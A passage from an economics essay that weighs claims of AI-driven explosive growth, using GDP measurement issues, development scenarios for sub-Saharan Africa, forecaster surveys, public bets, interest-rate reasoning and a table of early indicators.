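That is many times what most people pay for chatbots, but less than 0.6% of GDP. Counting the increase since 2025 would have raised growth by about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate may also include some benefits already in GDP, since people who use a chatbot at work produce more for their employers. The gain from free AI services is therefore real, but too small to be a boom that GDP fails to record.

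GDP could miss a transformation that came as longer life. Health economists often value a year of healthy life at around $100,000. If AI gave each of the roughly 340 million Americans one extra healthy year, the gain would be worth about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Hardly any of it would appear in GDP unless people spent the extra year working. If they spent it in retirement, GDP per person would fall slightly.

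Surveys and better statistics could in principle fix these problems, but Trammell argues that another would remain even with perfect data. In his example, an economy produces only food, and the amount grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. Everyone is better off, because they have as much food as they would have had anyway, plus music. But they gradually spend a larger share of their income on music, so measured growth falls from 5% towards 1%.

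GDP is still a good guide to which of two countries is richer, or whether a country is richer than it was 50 years ago, but Trammell argues that it is a poor guide to which of two possible futures is better. Prosperity could grow explosively without GDP doing so, or the reverse. Investment counts towards GDP, so if an economy doubled its robots every year and used them only to build more robots, its GDP would grow explosively while people lived exactly as before.

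Both sides can therefore be partly right, because Amodei's century of medical progress could arrive in a decade of 4% growth. His range of 10–20% growth, however, is a claim about GDP itself, so he can't defend it by saying that GDP leaves out the benefits.

### Whether people would notice the abundance

How a household fares in a boom depends on its income and on what it buys. A family might spend $20,000 a year on rent and child care and $30,000 on everything else. If AI halves the price of everything else, the family saves $15,000. But if rent and child care rise by 75%, because richer people bid for the same homes and carers, the family pays $15,000 more for them. If its income hasn't changed, it can buy exactly what it bought before.

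High growth might not raise that income, since owners of capital receive all of the gain in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. Families that own shares would feel much richer, while other families would mostly notice the cost of housing.

The benefits of free services are uneven too. In the Stanford survey, users wanted an average of $124.50 to go without AI for a month, but half would have accepted $11.40 or less. That median was up from $3.40 eight months earlier, in July 2025, so ordinary users are starting to value AI more. Most of the measured benefit still goes to a minority who value it much more highly.

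## Check the claim for poorer countries

The gap between households within a rich country is much smaller than the gap between countries. Amodei puts GDP per person at about $75,000 in the United States and $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, and writes that it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the United States but did little for sub-Saharan Africa.

Amodei guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. He suggests that a good goal would be for developing countries to be substantially healthier by then than rich countries are today. For the economy, he offers only a "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth, half from better decisions and half from the spread of technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per person in 5 to 10 years, and much of the rest of the developing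 world above the current American level. He sounded more confident at a 2026 summit in India. Outlook Business' *Benefits of AI to Be Bigger for Global South, India* (2026) reports that he said there that AI's benefits are more pronounced in the Global South than anywhere else.

### Where 20% growth leads

Amodei's 20% is growth in total GDP, but the comparison with China is per person, so population growth has to be subtracted. Portugal Global's *Sub-Saharan Africa continues to dominate the list of poorest countries* puts population growth at over 2% a year. The table uses 2.5% and ignores inflation.

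| GDP growth per year | $2,000 after ten years, if the population stays constant | After population growth | The same, starting from $1,533 | Years for $2,000 to reach China's 2024 level, after population growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3,300 | $2,500 | $2,000 | 79 |
| 10% | $5,200 | $4,100 | $3,100 | 27 |
| 20% | $12,400 | $9,700 | $7,400 | 12 |

China's GDP per person was $13,314 in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *China GDP per capita* (2026). So Amodei's statement is roughly right over ten years if the 20% is growth per person, but wrong over five, which would take GDP growth of about 50% a year.

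Amodei's starting figure is also a little high. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product Per Capita*, which reproduces World Bank data, shows $1,865 for sub-Saharan Africa in 2022 and $1,533 in 2024. Much of that fall came from weaker currencies, above all Nigeria's, rather than from lower output. His claim looks more plausible after adjusting for local prices. On that measure, China had about $27,000 per person in 2024 and sub-Saharan Africa had roughly $5,000, and 20% growth would close the gap in about 11 years.

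The claim about other developing countries is harder to defend. To pass $75,000 in ten years by growing 20% a year, a country has to start above $12,000. China and Mexico do, but India would go from about $2,700 to $17,000.

### The record, in Africa and East Asia

Africa's total GDP has grown by an average of 4.2% a year since 2000, but its real GDP per person has grown by only 1.1% a year since 1990, according to Brookings' *Foresight Africa 2025-2030* (2025). At 1.1%, income per person takes 63 years to double. But the African Development Bank (2025) projected growth above 5% in 21 African countries for 2025.

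Amodei's precedent is East Asia. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore each averaged annual growth of 8% to 10% for two decades or more, and China averaged about 10% for three. In 2008 the Commission on Growth and Development, chaired by the economist Michael Spence, found only 13 economies that had averaged 7% for at least 25 years since 1950. Botswana, which relied on diamonds and careful government, was the only one in sub-Saharan Africa. Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that periods of growth above 6% per person had lasted a median of nine years and typically ended with growth returning to about 2%.

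Growth of 20% a year has happened too, but in small oil producers. Guyana has averaged well above that since it began pumping oil in 2019. It has fewer than a million people, and foreign companies brought the equipment.

Most of East Asia's growth came from more machines, more schooling and more people in paid work. The economist Alwyn Young calculated that South Korean output outside farming grew by about 10% a year between 1966 and 1990, and that TFP growth accounted for only 1.7 percentage points of that. Families and firms saved heavily, people left farms for factories, and exporters earned the foreign currency to buy machinery.

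A simple calculation shows how much investment each growth rate needs. Suppose a country's capital is worth 2.5 times its annual output and 5% of it wears out each year. For capital to keep pace with output, investment as a share of GDP has to be

2.5 × (growth rate + 5%)

Growing at 10% a year would require investing 37.5% of GDP, close to what East Asian economies invested at their peak, and growing at 20% would require 62.5%. Sub-Saharan Africa invests about 22%, which by the same formula supports growth of just under 4%, roughly its actual rate. To grow at 20%, it would have to invest another 40% of GDP, or about $800 billion a year, based on the regional output of $1.98 trillion given in the World Bank's *Sub-Saharan Africa (IDA & IBRD countries)*. Foreign companies invested $97 billion in the whole of Africa in 2024, a record. AI could reduce the investment needed by getting more out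 of each power station or lorry, but it would have to do so on a scale no country has managed.

### Was better advice the missing input?

Amodei attributes ten of his twenty percentage points of growth to "AI finance ministers and central bankers". He argues that human planners produced East Asia's growth with a few policies, such as promoting exports, and that AI could use such policies better.

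The claim has some merit. Bad policy has ruined economies that had every other advantage, and a small country's finance ministry may have only a handful of trained economists. But East Asia's development policies have been public knowledge for half a century, and many governments that tried to copy them subsidized firms that never learned to export. South Korea's government had the political strength, which advice does not supply, to withdraw support from firms that failed, even those with powerful friends.

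South Africa's electricity crisis is a clear case of good advice going unused. A government white paper warned in 1998 that the country would run out of spare generating capacity by about 2007, a forecast that an AI could hardly have made more accurate. The government put off building new power stations, and the blackouts began at about the predicted time. In December 2007 President Thabo Mbeki admitted that the power company had been right.

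Advice also helps people less when they can't act on it. In a trial in Kenya, researchers gave small-business owners an AI mentor that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference to their profits or sales. Owners who had been doing well before the trial gained about 15%, while those who had been doing badly lost about 8%, apparently because they asked about harder problems. The mentor ran on a 2023 model, so a better one might do less harm, but the owners would still have little money to invest.

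Amodei accepts much of this. He names corruption and weak institutions as obstacles, doubts that governments should hand economic policy to an AI, and asks how to persuade them to listen to one at all. The ten percentage points of growth from better decisions are therefore the least supported part of the dream scenario.

### How quickly health advances reach the poorest

The record is better in health. The intensified campaign against smallpox began in 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The Center for Global Development's *Millions Saved* puts the campaign's cost at $23 million a year, two thirds of which came from the affected countries. So a determined campaign can reach the whole world in ten years, including places with hardly any doctors. The smallpox campaign had an unusually convenient tool, a vaccine that survived heat and worked in one dose. Amodei hopes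 for more tools like that, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine, or genetic changes that spread through mosquitoes without anyone treating a patient.

HIV treatment is a more typical case, and took about twice as long. Effective drug combinations became available in 1996 and cost over $10,000 a year per patient. Indian manufacturers cut the price to about $350 in 2001, and large aid programmes followed, but it took until about 2016 for half of the people living with HIV to receive treatment. Routine vaccination has also taken decades. The epidemiologist Seth Berkley says in Live Science's *This is a completely different level of anti-vaccine engagement* that about 50 years ago fewer than 5% of people received even one dose of any vaccine.

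New drugs can now reach poorer countries sooner. Lenacapavir, an HIV-prevention injection, reached Zambia and Eswatini in November 2025, five months after the US approved it. Generic versions should cost about $40 a year from 2027, compared with a US list price of over $28,000. But donors initially planned to supply only two million people over three years.

Amodei's "maybe 50%" within 5 to 10 years therefore has one precedent in its favour and several against. He also counts from the arrival of powerful AI, so the years of trials that new treatments need would use up part of that time. If a drug wins approval in year five, a campaign as fast as the one against smallpox would finish in year 15. The larger gains within the decade would probably come from remedies that already exist. Malaria, for example, still kills about 600,000 people a year, although doctors can cure nearly every case they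 catch early.

The goal of raising health in poor countries above today's level in rich countries looks unachievable on this timetable. Life expectancy is about 62 in sub-Saharan Africa and about 80 in rich countries. Rwanda, one of the fastest improvers, took two decades to gain about 19 years, while recovering from a genocide.

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated that health aid from all donors also fell by about a fifth in 2025, the year the United States closed its aid agency, USAID. Peter Sands, who runs the Global Fund, a large funder of HIV, tuberculosis and malaria treatment, argues in Devex's *Low-resource nations may leapfrog wealthier ones in using AI for health* that AI could help health programs do more with the remaining money. He adds that building the tools is easier than training staff to use them and then keeping technology companies from hiring those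 staff away.

### AI in classrooms, clinics and fields

Several trials have tested AI in poor countries. In Nigeria, a World Bank team reported in 2025 on a six-week after-school programme where secondary pupils used a chatbot with a teacher present. Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on a final test, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. The gain in English alone was 0.23. The effect is large for such a short programme, but the other pupils had no extra lessons, so some of it may come from the additional hours. Any effect on GDP would also take years, because a 15-year-old who learns faster in 2027 will not affect it much until the 2030s.

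The health evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi that worked with OpenAI. An AI system checked clinicians' notes during visits and flagged likely mistakes. Across almost 40,000 visits, clinicians with the system made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. But their patients did not report feeling significantly better than other patients. Most people who visit such a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need to be far larger to detect whether the system saves lives.

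Farming matters most for income because it employs so many people and pays them so little. *Unlocking the Potential* (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), a study from the IMF's African department, reports that AI advice sent to farmers' phones, some of it by plain text message, has already raised yields and incomes by more than 10% in some projects. India's government sent AI forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers in 2025. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends this kind of "small AI", meaning cheap tools that do one task in a local language.

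A 10% gain in a farmer's income is worth having, but it happens once. In the dream scenario, incomes would have to rise by more than that every year.

### Who can use it

Sub-Saharan Africa has taken up some technologies very quickly. It skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and by the end of 2024 Africa had 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion mobile-money accounts. People could buy phones one at a time, without waiting for a government or a power grid. Solar panels are now spreading in a similar way. Yet African GDP per person grew by 1.1% a year over the three decades in which mobile phones spread from almost nobody to most adults, so widespread adoption of a technology doesn't guarantee growth anywhere near 10%.

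AI also depends on electricity and internet access, which phones did not bring to everyone. About 570 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Schindler and colleagues report that 35 million gain access each year, but the population grows so fast that the number without it falls by only 5 million. At that rate, connecting everyone would take over a century. Regular power cuts affect 78% of firms and cost them an average of 8.4% of sales. In Africa as a whole, 38% of people use the internet, compared with 68% worldwide.

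The gap in AI use follows from this. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI during the quarter. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives the figures for the next quarter.

| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
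|---|---|---|
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap | 12.1 points | 12.6 points |

Both reports describe the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but in relative terms use grew slightly faster in the South (5.2%) than in the North (4.7%). Use also varies widely between countries. The share in the second quarter was 64.3% in Singapore, while iAfrica reports first-quarter figures of 23.1% in South Africa and 10.1% in Nigeria. Microsoft estimates use from activity on its own software and adjusts for other devices, so its estimates are least certain where most people go online by phone.

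Schindler and colleagues estimate how these obstacles affect growth, using the same task-based formula as Acemoglu. About four fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa involve little that today's AI can do. They estimate that under current conditions, AI would raise the region's productivity by 0.2% over ten years, against about 1% in Europe. With much faster adoption and better infrastructure, the gain would be 2.1%, and GDP would end up about 4% higher. An economy growing at 20% a year would add that 4% in under three months. The method is a fair guide to the effects of current AI. But as with the American estimates, it would miss new inventions, such as a far cheaper power grid, which makes it a poor guide to the effects of powerful AI.

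### The routes that AI may close

Amodei mentions in passing that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, treat this as the main danger. They argue that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, which poor countries sell, and to concentrate profits in a few firms, mostly in rich countries. In their view, AI could therefore reverse half a century of gains from trade.

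Suppose a shirt takes half an hour to sew. The labour costs $0.50 at $1 an hour and $10 at $20 an hour, so a clothing company will pay $1 to ship the shirt from a poor country. If a machine in the rich country can sew it for $1.20, wages in the poor country have to fall below $0.40 an hour for the factory to stay there. Once the machine can sew it for less than the $1 shipping cost, the factory can't compete at any wage. South Korea, Taiwan and China all started with work of this kind.

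Service exports are in more immediate danger, because AI already does much of what call centres and back offices do. In the Philippines, that industry employs about 1.8 million people and brings in roughly 8% of GDP. The American government could tax AI companies to compensate American office workers, but call-centre workers in Manila would have no claim on that money.

The poorest countries have fewer such jobs to lose. Schindler and colleagues put 13% of African jobs at significant risk of replacement, compared with around 30% in Europe. The larger problem is the jobs that are never created. By 2030 sub-Saharan Africa will need up to 15 million new jobs each year. In East Asia, export factories employed the people who left farming. Robots still handle soft cloth badly, so a country such as Ethiopia may have some years left to attract clothing factories. But a company that builds one expects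 to run it for a decade or more, so it has to decide now whether cheap labour will still be an advantage when robots improve.

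## Compare the scenarios with statistics, surveys and bets

A company choosing a factory site now can't wait to see how fast the world grows in the 2030s. Official statistics are the obvious place to look for earlier signs. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in July–September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth a full year at the quarter's pace would bring, so output rose by about 1.1% in those three months. Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose even faster, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

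| US measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Real GDP, July–September 2026 | 4.3% |
| Labour productivity outside farming, July–September 2026 | 4.9% |
| The same, over the last four quarters | 2.4% |
| Average since the end of 2019 | 2.3% |
| Average from 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% |

The 4.9% is the highest quarterly figure since 2020, but over longer periods productivity growth looks ordinary. Its average since 2019 is 0.8 points higher than in the previous business cycle, though that cycle was unusually weak and the new one began three years before ChatGPT. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows that GDP grew at a rate of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports an early estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of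 2026.

### Building AI and using it

GDP rises when companies build data centres, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for them. Suppose a company imports $10 billion of chips and pays American electricians $3 billion to install them. Investment rises by $13 billion, but statisticians subtract the $10 billion of imports, so GDP rises by $3 billion. If a law firm later uses those chips to review 20% more contracts with the same staff, the gain from using AI appears in productivity.

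Much of the recent growth comes from investment. Brown attributes the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, including AI construction and software. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites Business Today's figure that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to growth over the four quarters to September. That would be about half of all growth if GDP grew roughly as fast as business output (2.6%). But Furman's estimate that data centres have raised GDP by only about 0.3% is a better guide, because the larger figure presumably counts imported equipment.

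Productivity is the better measure of AI use, but it is still imperfect. Over the last year, output outside farming rose 2.6% while hours worked rose only 0.2%. Firms might be getting more done with AI, or they might be hiring cautiously and working their staff harder. Manufacturing productivity fell 0.1% over the same year, so the gains came from other industries. This fits with heavy AI use in offices, but also with several other explanations, such as a good year for retail chains.

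### Why early figures fit both views

AI's effect so far should be too small to see in GDP statistics. Korinek and colleagues' inputs for mid-2026 imply that AI has raised productivity by about 0.3% in total since 2022 (0.6 × 14% × 10% × a log gain of 30–45%). The BEA's revision of annualized third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3% changed the level of GDP by about 0.2%, two thirds as much as AI's estimated total effect.

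Productivity growth in a typical year differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, because of recessions, recoveries and measurement errors. The time needed to detect a change is roughly

years of data = (2 × 1.5 ÷ extra growth per year)²

An extra 0.5 points a year would take 36 years to confirm in this way, and an extra 1 point would take nine. An extra 5 points would stand out in the first year. National statistics can therefore rule out an explosion that is already under way, but they can't yet distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from Aghion and Bunel's. They also can't show whether a small effect is about to grow, because adoption that follows an S-shaped curve starts slowly whether it levels off at 5% of work or at 50%.

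### What happens in firms that use AI

Studies of firms can detect smaller effects. In early 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements and the European Investment Bank compared more than 12,000 European firms and estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no loss of jobs in the short run. Better-managed firms tend to adopt AI first, so the economists predicted each firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, which reduces the bias from management quality but may not remove it. If the same gain applied in the United States, where about a third of employees work at firms that use AI, national productivity would see a one-time rise of about 1.3%.

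In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published in February 2026 by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, over 80% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity in the past three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year. They may overlook a gain of a few per cent, but they would probably notice one of 20%.

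A third study found that when American manufacturers adopted AI, their productivity at first fell by a little over one percentage point, but early adopters later grew faster than others, which fits the J-curve. Messer, who runs an AI company, uses the J-curve in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) to predict that AI will take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, instead of the fifteen that computers took. The manufacturers' data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study is better evidence that a dip can happen than of how long today's dip will last.

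### What 560 people forecast

Researchers can survey forecasters about years for which there are no statistics yet. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. Respondents forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, first based on their own view of AI and then assuming each of three levels of AI progress.

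| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do by then | Chance according to economists |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; wash dishes as quickly as a person | 47% |
| Rapid | Outperform all freelance programmers; help in any home or factory; cut years of research to months or days | 14% |

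AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The rapid scenario is therefore more demanding than Amodei's definition of powerful AI, which doesn't require robots.

The median forecast in every group was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with about 2% in typical government and private forecasts for the medium term. Economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050 if progress was rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, calculates that the extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. In the rapid scenario, economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly half of the drop. Their 80% range for growth was 1% to 7%, entirely below Amodei's range of 10–20%.

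The 14% is the most dated part of the study, because respondents answered months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Many would probably give a higher figure now. But even an economist who became certain of rapid progress would, based on the median answers, raise their growth forecast only from 2.5% to about 3.5%.

That 3.5% is hard to defend. The economists pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and the time needed to build power plants, which are good reasons to expect little change by 2030. But by 2050, firms would have had 20 years to use robots and software that do nearly every job as cheaply as people, and most growth models predict much faster growth then. Either the economists expect obstacles to last a very long time, or they didn't take the scenario literally. The survey is good evidence of what economists expect over the next few years, but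 weaker evidence of what would happen if machines could replace most labour.

### Why company forecasts are so much higher

Dario Amodei has spoken of growth of 10–15% a year, and Moll and Imas also quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. These are prominent individuals, whereas the AI company employees in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a median forecast of 2.5%, like the other groups'. Forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups. People with extreme expectations have more reason to publish them, and companies have more reason to publicise high ones.

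Published forecasts also address different questions. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Twelve are 2.8 points or lower. The other two, 18 and 30, come from models in which machines take over all or most of the work. The 18 is for a scenario in which AI can do everything within 20 years, and the 30 is from Epoch AI's GATE model. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

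Several of the twelve low estimates borrow from earlier work, so counting them as independent exaggerates the agreement on slow growth. Estimates for Europe by IMF economists and for the United States by the Penn Wharton Budget Model both reuse Acemoglu's outdated assumption that only 23% of exposed tasks will be worth automating. A European Central Bank estimate also uses his framework. The Bank for International Settlements assumed a productivity gain of 1.5 points, based partly on Goldman Sachs's forecast, and calculated its effects.

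Cunningham argues that the two camps disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this, but found that most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was about how very capable AI would affect the economy. Their evidence is stronger because they asked the same people about both questions. Their finding also explains why impressive new models do little to resolve the disagreement.

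Debate hasn't settled much either. In Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), Matt Clancy, the sceptic in the 2023 debate with Besiroglu, describes a 2022 forecasting tournament. The participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts, estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median was initially 5% among superforecasters and 25% among experts. They read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% and the experts' was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments and still did not converge.

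Clancy's explanation is that the arguments on both sides are weak, so people sensibly stay close to their initial beliefs. Suppose one person gives explosive growth a 2.5% chance and another gives it 25%, and both see evidence that is twice as likely if explosive growth is coming than if it isn't. They should move to about 5% and 40%, which are still far apart. Evidence that is 20 times as likely would move them to 34% and 87%, and both would then have to take explosive growth seriously. A year of 10% growth would be evidence that strong, but a new economic model rarely is, because its result depends on assumptions that nobody has tested.

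### Bets with dates

Moll's *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed in August 2026, is about whether real GDP per person in the United States will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033.

| For fast growth | Stake | Against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

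The side betting on fast growth wins if US GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Comparing with the earlier peak matters because output can jump after a slump. In spring 2021, US GDP was about 12% higher than a year before, mostly because the economy had reopened after lockdowns. The figures come from the BEA, and the population includes only humans, even if statisticians someday count AI systems. If the rise is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the BEA's third estimate. The stakes are adjusted for consumer price inflation. Nobody has put money aside, so payment depends on the losers' honour.

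At odds of four to one, taking the fast side of the bet makes sense for anyone who thinks 15% growth has more than a 20% chance, and taking the other side makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance is lower. The bet doesn't show how far either side's estimate is from 20%. The odds also need some adjustment, because $40,000 is worth less to a person who has just become much richer, although MacAskill's winnings would go to charity. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) agrees with Moll but treats the disagreement as genuine. The bet had apparently grown by November. EconoTimes reports that Moll now stands to lose $80,000 or win $20,000, and that Patel has joined MacAskill's side.

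The threshold is very high. MacAskill would lose even if GDP per person grew by 14% a year for seven years, which would make Americans two and a half times as rich. The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario would be very close to the threshold, since its 15.4% growth in total GDP comes to about 15% per person. A win for Moll would therefore be evidence against explosive growth by 2033, but it would provide little evidence about whether 5% or 10% growth is possible.

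An earlier wager addresses the weaknesses of GDP by also counting energy use. Under the terms in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett wins if, before 2043, either world output or world energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%. A boom in robots and factories would show up in energy use even if statisticians mismeasured its output.

Elon Musk has made a forecast that people can check much sooner. On 18 September 2026 he guessed that AI would roughly double American growth in 2027, from about 2% to about 4%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Twelve days later he guessed that growth would be more than 50% higher than in 2026, "so >3.3%", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026) reports. The threshold in the second forecast depends on growth in 2026, and would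 rise to 3.75% if that growth is 2.5% instead of 2.2%.

The BEA should publish its first estimate of 2027 growth in late January 2028. A result below 3% would count against Musk. A result of 4% would make him right about growth but not necessarily about AI, because the American economy grew that fast in the late 1990s, and spending on data centres could produce much of the growth. That result also wouldn't distinguish his view from that of Moll and Imas, whose baseline is 4–5%.

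### What interest rates should do

People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. A student who is certain of a large salary next year, for example, might happily borrow to live better now. If everyone expected this, lenders would be scarce and interest rates would rise. Economists write the relationship as

real interest rate = impatience + σ × expected growth in consumption per person

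where the real rate is the rate after inflation, and σ measures how much people dislike having less now than later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) set impatience at 1% and σ at 1. Certain growth of 2% then gives a real interest rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives 31%. In the data they studied, real rates had never gone above 5%. Fear of extinction should raise rates too, since people who may not live to spend their savings have little reason to save. A high rate would therefore not be purely good news.

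Nobody is certain, however, which weakens the test considerably. Suppose investors give a 20% chance to ten years of 22% growth, and otherwise expect 2%. In the same model, the ten-year real rate rises only from 3% to about 4.9%. With a 10% chance, it rises to 3.9%. The increases are small because an extra dollar matters little to someone who is seven times richer, so investors value a bond mostly for what it pays if growth stays at 2%.

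At the end of 2025, inflation-protected US government bonds paid a little under 2% above inflation over ten years and about 2.6% over thirty. These yields are not evidence that investors expected a century of growth in a decade. Borrowing costs have risen in 2026, but inflation, which reached 3.8% in October, is a more ordinary explanation than expectations of very fast growth. A real ten-year rate of 5% would be much harder to explain without either very fast growth or a loss of trust in the government's finances.

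Low interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Also, if most savers expect AI to take their jobs, they have good reason to save more, which holds rates down even when total output is about to rise quickly. Technology companies are investing as if the gains will be large. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) reports that their $1 trillion bet on AI may require productivity to nearly triple. Bond prices are therefore useful evidence against a consensus that explosive growth is near, but they can't rule out a one-in-ten chance of it.

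### What to watch first

The thresholds below are rough judgements based partly on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios and partly on how much each measure normally varies. The measures that should move first are at the top.

| Measure | Latest reading | Would favour fast change | Would favour slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of research at a leading AI company due to AI | 1.7 times | 3 times by late 2027 | Still about 2 times |
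| Share of the economy's work done with AI | About 1.4% | Above 4% by the end of 2027 | Below 3% at the end of 2028 |
| Extra productivity growth in the industries that use AI most | No clear gap | 3 points a year for two years | Less than 1 point |
| Labour productivity, whole economy outside farming | 2.4% over a year | Above 4% for two years, with hours not falling | 1.5–2.5% |
| Workers' share of output outside farming | 52.7% | Below 50% by the end of 2028 | 51–53% |
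| Industrial robots installed each year | Doubled in ten years | Up 50% a year for two years | Up less than 15% a year |
| Phase 2 success of AI-discovered drugs | 4 out of 10 | At least half of 50 or more | Close to the usual 29% |

The Institute's modest scenario reaches the 4% in the second row only in 2030. Passing that level two years early would show that firms are handing over work much faster than they did with earlier technologies. Surveys can measure this only if they cover hours of work, not just whether a firm uses AI.

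The fourth row includes a condition about hours to avoid a false alarm. Productivity also rose quickly in 2009 and 2010, when firms had laid off staff in a recession and the remaining workers kept output going. The workers' share of output could also be misread. It is already at its lowest since records began in 1947, but it had been falling for two decades before AI could have had much effect on it.

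Employment among young workers may be a good early signal, but the evidence conflicts. One study that Karger and colleagues review found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it did not come from firms that had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand for new staff in those occupations, may have caused part of both declines.

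The rows may also support different scenarios. If AI research goes three times as fast while AI's share of work stays below 3%, AI is improving faster than organisations can use it, as Narayanan expects. If office productivity jumps but robot installations do not, the economy may get a large one-time gain and then slow down once firms have automated the work that computers can do. Growth of 22% a year would require almost every row to pass its threshold, and robot installations would have to pass theirs by about 2030 for the whole economy to follow within Amodei's decade.
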